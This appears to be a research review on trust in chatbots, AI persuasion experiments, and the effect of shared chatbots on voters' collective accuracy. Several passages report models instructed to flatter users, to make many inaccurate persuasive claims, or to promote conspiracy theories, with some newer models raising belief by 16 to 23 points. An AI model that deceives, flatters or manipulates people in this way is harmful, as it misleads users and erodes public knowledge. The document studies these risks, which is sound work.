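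Warren and colleagues tested simpler "factuality indicators", such as a label of high or low confidence, a percentage, or icons showing sources. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers.

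The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so these indicators could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People rated right answers about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. The results suggest that if every right answer carried a high-confidence indicator and every wrong one a low-confidence indicator, the gap would grow to about 0.3 points, which is still small. People might respond more strongly once they had learned from experience that the indicator was dependable.

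Users would also need to know what a confidence percentage meant. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some understood it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Links, contradictions and counterarguments

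Source links let users check an answer against something other than the model. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an answer without links or explanations agreed with 67% of the AI's right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. They did worse than chance because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With links, people agreed with 73% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so the links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones and didn't just lower their trust. Explanations increased agreement with both right answers (to 78%) and wrong ones (to 83%).

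When the AI was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't, but more careful people may be more likely to open links. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides. Some participants wrote that having links at all made an answer more credible, so a useless link could increase trust in a wrong answer.

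Contradictions within an answer can also alert readers to errors. One AI answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and those questions may have been easier to judge. The other nine were consistent, so readers can't conclude much from the absence of contradictions.

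A chatbot can also give the case against its own answer. In the exam study from the previous section, Palod and colleagues showed one group arguments for and against each answer. This group accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw summaries of the model's reasoning also did better than the answer-only group on both counts (66% and 51%). With 25 people in each group, all of these differences could be due to chance.

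### Five ways to judge an expert

Someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, assessments by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of a personal stake or bias, and track records.

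Goldman thought that a layperson who can't follow the technical details may still notice which of two experts better answers the other's objections. This is a poor way to judge a chatbot, because it can argue fluently for a wrong answer and there is usually no rival expert to object.

Chatbots have no credential equivalent to a doctor's licence, and their test scores may not show how well they advise the public. In the Oxford trial, models scored well on written medical cases but did not do as well in conversations with ordinary people.

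The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what we should do when we don't know which experts have biases or interests that differ from ours, and suggests that this is our usual situation. It is certainly usual for chatbot users, because the relevant interests are mostly the provider's, and users rarely know what instructions the provider has given the model.

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. Chatbot users get this kind of feedback when they run code or cook a recipe, but many never learn whether a medical or legal answer was right. They also can't infer much about the reliability of a chatbot's legal answers from how well its recipes turn out.

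Researchers can establish a chatbot's track record more easily than a doctor's because they can ask it thousands of questions in a day. Users therefore lack this information mainly because nobody regularly publishes it in a form they can use.

### When several chatbots agree

Agreement is the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to obtain, because anyone can put the same question to a second chatbot. But it is strong evidence only if the two chatbots would not make the same mistakes. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Even if a thousand followers agree with the guru, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

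Chatbots learn from much of the same text and often search the same web pages, so they can make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a doctor and a chatbot were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, and they were right in 98% of the cases where they agreed. Suppose instead that two chatbots each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, but 15 of those are the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. They will agree on 87 questions and be right on 75 of those, or 86%, so their agreement raises a user's chance of having the right answer by only six percentage points.

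In the audit of voting information, for example, five of the six chatbots gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a signature. A voter who asked two of the six at random would have a two-thirds chance of getting the old deadline from both.

Yazan and colleagues, however, found that people who consulted another AI source answered more accurately. The researchers had decided in advance when their chatbot would be wrong, though, so another chatbot was less likely than usual to make the same mistake. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because when two chatbots contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

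### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in a 2013 talk that increasing trust is the wrong aim. In her view, trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. The investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. People and institutions cannot make others trust them, but they can be competent, honest and reliable, and provide evidence of this that others can judge.

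This argument counts against some of the advice given to AI providers. Kelley and colleagues recommend telling users that AI is improving and that its makers test it, partly because respondents liked phrases such as "constantly improving" and "rigorous testing". These phrases may raise trust, but they don't help a user decide whether to believe an answer about her pension. O'Neill makes a similar point about transparency, arguing that publishing a lot of information does little good if people can't assess it.

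Error rates for each subject would be more useful. One figure can't sum up results as varied as those of the 2026 election audits. Rates for pensions, drug interactions or voting rules should be measured on the current version of the model, in each language, using questions people really ask. They would give users reason to trust a chatbot more on some subjects than on others, but wouldn't show which individual answers were wrong.

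The tests would also need to be independent. A provider that chooses its own questions can choose easy ones, and a provider that knows the questions in advance can train its model on them. Auditors could keep the questions secret until after each test, then publish them so that others could check the marking. If auditors also asked pharmacists or benefits offices the same questions, members of the public could compare a chatbot with the people they might otherwise ask.

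Finally, someone should have to answer for mistakes. O'Neill observes that a shop that promises to take back unwanted clothes gives customers a reason to trust it, because it has made itself vulnerable to them. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers who filed documents with citations that AI had invented.

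In these cases, a company or a professional stood between the AI and the public. It is less clear who would have to compensate someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot at home and gets a wrong answer with a disclaimer underneath. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclaimers give organisations much legal protection, but testing this in court may be too expensive for an individual with a small loss.

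### The cost of checking

The respondent who complained that checking defeats the purpose of AI had a point. People consult experts such as doctors because they lack the time or knowledge to work things out for themselves. A user who researches every answer from a chatbot may gain little by asking it first.

Checking is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the effort:

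chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a three-minute check reveals 80% of its mistakes. Checking would then catch a mistake in 4% of answers, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 75 minutes or do equivalent harm. By that standard, it is worth checking the dose of a medicine but not most trivia.

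People with limited time to check a chatbot's answers would catch many more mistakes if they knew its error rate on each subject. Someone who asks 100 questions on a subject where the chatbot is right 98% of the time and 100 on another where it is right 70% of the time will get 32 wrong answers. If she has time to check half of the 200 answers and her checks are perfect, she will find about 16 of the mistakes by choosing at random, but 30 if she knows the error rates and checks every answer on the harder subject.

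Other people can also do some of the checking for users. Patients rely on regulators and manufacturers to test pills and on pharmacists to check prescriptions. Independent audits could similarly check chatbots' answers to common questions, where one test serves millions of users. Audits can help much less with questions that depend on one person's circumstances, such as whether a new symptom matters given their medical history. Users would still have to check those answers themselves or ask someone who knows their case.

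## Does trust in chatbots make people easier to persuade?

Chatbots can change people's minds, but this may be because their arguments would be convincing from any source, rather than because people trust chatbots. Experiments suggest that general trust in AI matters less than how much relevant information a chatbot provides, although people become harder to persuade when they suspect the chatbot's motives.

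### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

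| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement could be due to chance.

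In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3p more.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

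Trust in AI probably doesn't explain AI's lead, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Some may have guessed, since the AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly.

### Why the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate

The AI's speed seems to explain much of its advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were consistently more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

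An earlier and larger study pointed to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that used one of eight persuasion strategies. Models moved opinion by 10.6 points when instructed to provide facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to people's moral values moved opinion less than those simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, a common worry about AI, added less than a point. The number of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested.

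Many of the extra claims were false. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI using all the most persuasive methods together would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

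The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may also be avoidable, since one kind of additional training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

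### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments were paid to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot much like commercial ones, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for about four weeks before the experiment began.

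For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be due to chance. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

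Many people never received the covert message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the message by dividing the average effect by the share who received it because of the experiment:

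0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so low exposure can't explain the whole gap. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert messages were weeks old.

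People who had trusted the chatbot before the experiment moved slightly more than those who had not (0.060 compared with 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The open conversation provides better evidence about trust, because it shows that a chatbot can persuade people without seeming impartial. Participants considered that AI far more biased than one that chatted about autumn, and far more likely to be trying to persuade them, yet it changed many of their minds.

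Ordinary users would probably encounter even less covert persuasion than these participants, who were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Users who do bring up politics are also likely to be more politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

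### The same message with different labels

Researchers can test more directly whether trust causes persuasion by keeping a message the same and changing its apparent author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and named no author for the rest.

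The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with an advantage of up to about three points for the human label, but not with a large one. Messages with the AI label were just as persuasive as messages with no label. Older people reacted somewhat less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment took place in July 2024 and used policies on which few people have firm views, so the results might differ for a subject such as abortion.

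Labels have a clearer effect on how people judge a message. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people trusted comments more when a label attributed them to a human instead of AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. But Gallegos and colleagues note that such ratings don't reliably predict whether an argument changes people's opinions.

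Labeling an argument as AI-written can also make it more persuasive. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that participants were more open to opposing political views when they thought the arguments came from AI, because they considered AI more objective. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that they were also more willing to share those arguments. Readers may therefore consider AI less trustworthy than a human expert but also less partisan, and the effects on persuasion could partly cancel out.

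Conversations about conspiracy theories show a similar pattern. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that AI could reduce these beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI.

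### General trust and suspicion of motives

The strongest evidence that trust matters comes from measuring people's attitudes towards AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued. An increase of one standard deviation in trust widened the gap in belief change between people who heard arguments for the theory and those who heard arguments against it by 5.4 points. That gap was about 26 points in the first of the four experiments.

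But the researchers did not assign trust at random, and people who trust AI may simply be easier to persuade in general. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, although surveys consistently find that users trust chatbots more than non-users do. Experience with AI may make people both more trusting and harder to persuade.

Warning people about AI persuasion can make a chatbot less persuasive without clearly lowering their general trust in AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much participants' opinions changed during a political conversation with AI. Their trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to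 chance. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue made no clear further difference.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. A banner warning that it might agree with participants even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not clearly make them less sure they were right or more willing to apologise. However, trust fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a similarly small fall in the chatbot's influence.

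The two warnings may have worked differently because people can counter a political argument, whereas someone told that she was right has little reason to argue. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found signs of such resistance. They told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, then had it correct a misconception about economics. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%, and participants who saw it wrote longer and more argumentative replies.

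A warning that protects people from a misleading chatbot can also stop them learning from an accurate one. In that experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to remain truthful and argue for the view most economists hold, so suspicion made people less accurate. Without a warning, 34% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

General trust in AI therefore seems to matter less than the amount of relevant information. Limiting the AI's speed and message length reduced its effect by about 30%, while changing the label from a human expert to AI made no clear difference. Doubts about a chatbot's goodwill matter more, and a warning about its motives can reduce persuasion at least as much as limiting the information it provides. Even after Orchinik and Rand's warning, opinions still changed about half as much as without it. None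 of these experiments varied both trust and the number of claims, so they can't give a precise ranking.

### Moved by true and false claims alike

Low trust doesn't protect people very well if they can't tell true claims from false ones. In the experiments with champion debaters, people were barely more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

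The first section's example of Ada and Ben shows why this matters. Ada accepted 80% of both right and wrong answers, while Ben accepted 97.5% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose each claim they accept moves their opinion by 0.3 points, about the average for an additional claim in the 2025 study. One chatbot argues for a true conclusion with 27 true claims and 3 false ones, and another argues for a false conclusion with 15 of each.

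| Listener | Movement towards the true conclusion | Movement towards the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Ada, if she were half as trusting | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Ben | 8.0 points | 4.8 points |

Lower trust makes Ada harder to persuade of anything, true or false. Ben moves further towards the truth and less far towards the falsehood because he can tell true claims from false ones. But he still moves towards the falsehood, mostly because the chatbot selected true claims to support it.

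Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments produced results much like Ada's. In the first, they removed nearly all the safeguards from GPT-4o. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in each direction. Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for conspiracies.

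Changing the model's instructions worked better than relying on listeners to notice errors. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as effective at countering them. Sometimes it refused to argue for a conspiracy theory or ended up arguing against it. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

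Newer models differed greatly in how readily they misled people. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Do conspiracy beliefs stay lower?

Reducing belief in conspiracy theories is among the best-supported benefits of persuasive chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Long-established theories are easier to counter because investigators have already gathered the evidence, and an AI can find the facts relevant to whatever a believer mentions.

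Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether AI could reduce conspiracy beliefs while events were still unclear. They recruited people with conspiratorial views in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, talking to the AI lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated conversation did, and about six points more than reading a list of known facts. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking what would support the theory.

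The effects can last but usually shrink. In earlier research, people's belief in the conspiracy theories they had discussed was still lower two months later. For ordinary political opinions, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 study, and about 14% remained after five to ten months in the later study of debaters.

Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit extends to new theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a man for planning another. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about a later church shooting, though they scored about three points lower on belief in conspiracies in general.

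### Competing messages and actual behaviour

Most of these experiments gave participants only one side of an argument, whereas voters in a campaign hear from rival candidates, journalists and friends. The closest thing to a test of competing messages was a correction given after an AI had persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, another AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. The correction came immediately and addressed each claim directly, which rarely happens when people use chatbots at home.

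*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement can reach people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments also do not account for whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to contact them through AI. Voters who object might end the conversation or think less of the candidate.

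Changing an opinion doesn't always change what someone is willing to do. In the last of Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to an AI. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models, even though three of the models had greatly increased private belief.

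These were still statements about what people would do. The donation experiment measured real behaviour, but participants could give away at most a £1 bonus they had just received. Persuading people to change their vote, stop taking a medicine or give away their savings could be much harder.

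## What happens to public knowledge when many people ask the same few systems?

There is fairly good evidence that chatbots inform individual voters about as well as search engines do. But the public as a whole could still become more likely to be wrong if it relies on a few chatbots, because everyone who asks the same system can make the same mistake at once.

### What voters learn from chatbots

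*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey with randomised trials. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of July 4, 2024. In the previous four weeks, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

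*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary, describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". The survey question was broader, and someone who had asked a chatbot only about the war in Ukraine could have answered yes. When the same people picked their sources of political information from a list, 9% chose chatbots and 54% chose television.

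In the trials, 2,858 people recruited through Prolific rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of these topics, and rated the statements again. In the first trial, with 1,147 people, some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to separate true from false by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

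The claim in the title is slightly too strong, however, because the trial found no detectable difference between the two methods, which is weaker than finding that they are equal. The plausible range for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so it could be as much as half the size of the effect of research itself. Luettgau and colleagues had decided to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the whole plausible range would have to fall within those limits to show that the difference is negligible.

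The answer key was also imperfect. It listed as true the claim that renewables provide 50% of British energy, which is roughly right for electricity but far too high for total energy. Such errors affect both groups, so they probably don't favour either method.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o remained about as informative when researchers told it to flatter or persuade participants. But the persuasion instructions allowed only true information, and persuasive chatbots can become less accurate without that restriction, as the previous section described. The chatbots date from 2024, before most could search the web, and many search engines now show AI summaries, so chatbots and web search are harder to separate today.

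### How many voters ask

Only 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots to prepare for the 2026 midterm elections, according to a Pew survey of 5,273 people in October (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults.

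Other surveys give higher figures for broader questions. *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cites a September poll by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, in which about one in five voters said they consult chatbots for election news and voting. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, although only 1% preferred to get news this way. In Britain, 13% of 1,000 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they talk to chatbots to form their political opinions, according to *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026). Barron works for MHP, a communications firm that sells analysis of chatbots' answers.

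### More accurate voters, a less accurate majority

The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, showed that a crowd can be far more accurate than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a bypass would reduce traffic in the town centre. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

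chance the majority is right = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 98%

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The majority does so well because individual mistakes mostly cancel out.

If all 101 voters follow one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the chatbot is. The table shows the results when only some voters follow the chatbot and the rest still judge for themselves.

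| Voters who follow the chatbot | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| All 101 | 90% | 90% |

The first 30 followers cause nearly all the harm. When the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the other 71 voters would have to be right to outvote them, which almost never happens. Beyond those 30, each new follower becomes better informed, and the majority's accuracy barely falls any further.

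For very large electorates, Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a limit on how many people can copy one source before the theorem's guarantee fails:

share who copy < d ÷ (1 + d)

Here d is a voter's chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. For voters who are right 60% of the time, d is 0.2 and the limit is about 17%. If a smaller share of voters than this copy the source, the independent voters can outvote them even when the source is wrong. The 8% of Americans who used chatbots for election information are well under this limit, and many of them presumably didn't just copy the answer. But on a harder question, where voters are right only 52% of the time, the limit is about 4%.

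The theorem assumes that there are two options, that one of them is correct, and that voters are right more often than not. Elections fit these assumptions poorly because people who want different things from a government can vote for different parties without any of them making a mistake. The theorem therefore applies more to the factual beliefs behind a vote than to the vote itself.

### When voters already share their mistakes

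Voters' errors were never fully independent, since people watched the same television channels and read the same newspapers long before chatbots. Suppose that on a disputed question, 20 of the 101 voters repeat what they heard on one party's favourite channel, and another 20 repeat the opposite from a rival channel. Their votes cancel out, so the other 61 voters decide. If these are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time, so switching everyone to the chatbot lowers the majority's accuracy by four percentage points instead of eight.

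With 40 voters in each camp, only 21 are left to decide, and the majority is right about 83% of the time. Following the chatbot would then raise the majority's accuracy by about seven points. The gain is larger if most voters follow a single bad source. If 60 of them repeat a channel that is right 70% of the time, the majority can do little better than 70%.

Mistaken beliefs cause the most trouble when many people share them. If a popular myth leaves each voter with only a 40% chance of being right, Condorcet's calculation makes the majority less likely to be right than a single voter. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A chatbot that usually refutes the myth would greatly improve those odds, and chatbots in the voting audit described earlier refuted most of the false claims researchers gave them.

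Using several chatbots would help too, if they made different mistakes. If a third of the voters followed each of three chatbots, and each chatbot was right 90% of the time with unrelated errors, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Real chatbots fall somewhere between one shared source and several independent ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites measurements in which pairs of leading models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. But *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests.

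Disagreement between chatbots can be a healthy sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. If chatbots that are right 90% of the time hardly ever disagree, they are probably making the same mistakes.

### Do chatbots narrow people's views?

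Newer language models make more varied factual claims than older ones but still offer less variety than web search, according to earlier research described in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). Chatbots can also draw heavily on a few sources. When MHP put 100 questions about British local politics to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the government's website drew 2,641 citations, nearly three times as many as *The Guardian* in second place. Official sites are a sensible source for practical information such as bin collections, but less suitable for judging the government's performance.

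Users' own views may also move towards the middle. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question rose by nearly 70% after people had used language models extensively. Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the leading chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the chatbots were tested by discussing 61 political topics with simulated users, half of whom had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. The analysis therefore shows the direction in which chatbots push users, but not whether real people would change their views.

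There is some evidence that real people can become less hostile to the other side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had assigned a party and an opinion. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied what participants expected of its party. Ordinary chatbots do not claim to belong to a party, so the result shows what a chatbot can be designed to do rather than what everyday use does.

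Less extreme opinions are not always more accurate. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until two Australian researchers showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. A chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have steered patients and students away from the correct view. *On Epistemic Diversity* cites the philosopher Zollman's argument that communities do better in the long run when they stay divided for a time, because agreeing too quickly can leave them with an inferior theory.

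### Do chatbots make people more certain?

The best-known figures on whether chatbots entrench people's existing views come from the Global Dialogues surveys, in which 44.5% of participants said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and 4.8% felt less certain. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that AI was a third as likely as social media to cause doubt, and concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more strongly. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins University researcher quoted in Tech Times UK, worries that voters will "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

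The figures can't show whether this has happened, because they are self-reports, people may misjudge how their beliefs have changed, and nobody tested whether the beliefs were true. Becoming more certain is also the right response to good evidence. A well-informed woman would probably tell a pollster she felt more certain overall after using an honest and accurate chatbot, which would confirm most of her beliefs, or a sycophantic one, which would agree with everything she said.

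The British trials are more informative because they measured beliefs before and after the research. GPT-4o did not clearly entrench participants' political views more when told to be as sycophantic as possible than when given its ordinary instructions. But participants used it for a single session, on topics the researchers picked. Someone who discusses immigration with an agreeable chatbot every week for a year might react differently, although Velez and colleagues note that few users raise any given political topic.

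### Who pays for the reporting?

Chatbots depend on journalism for much of their information about current events. In MHP's test, about 80% of citations were to earned media, meaning coverage that an organisation neither buys nor publishes itself. Barron attributes this largely to journalism. If readers get the story from a chatbot instead of the newspaper, the paper loses the advertising and subscription revenue that pays for its reporters.

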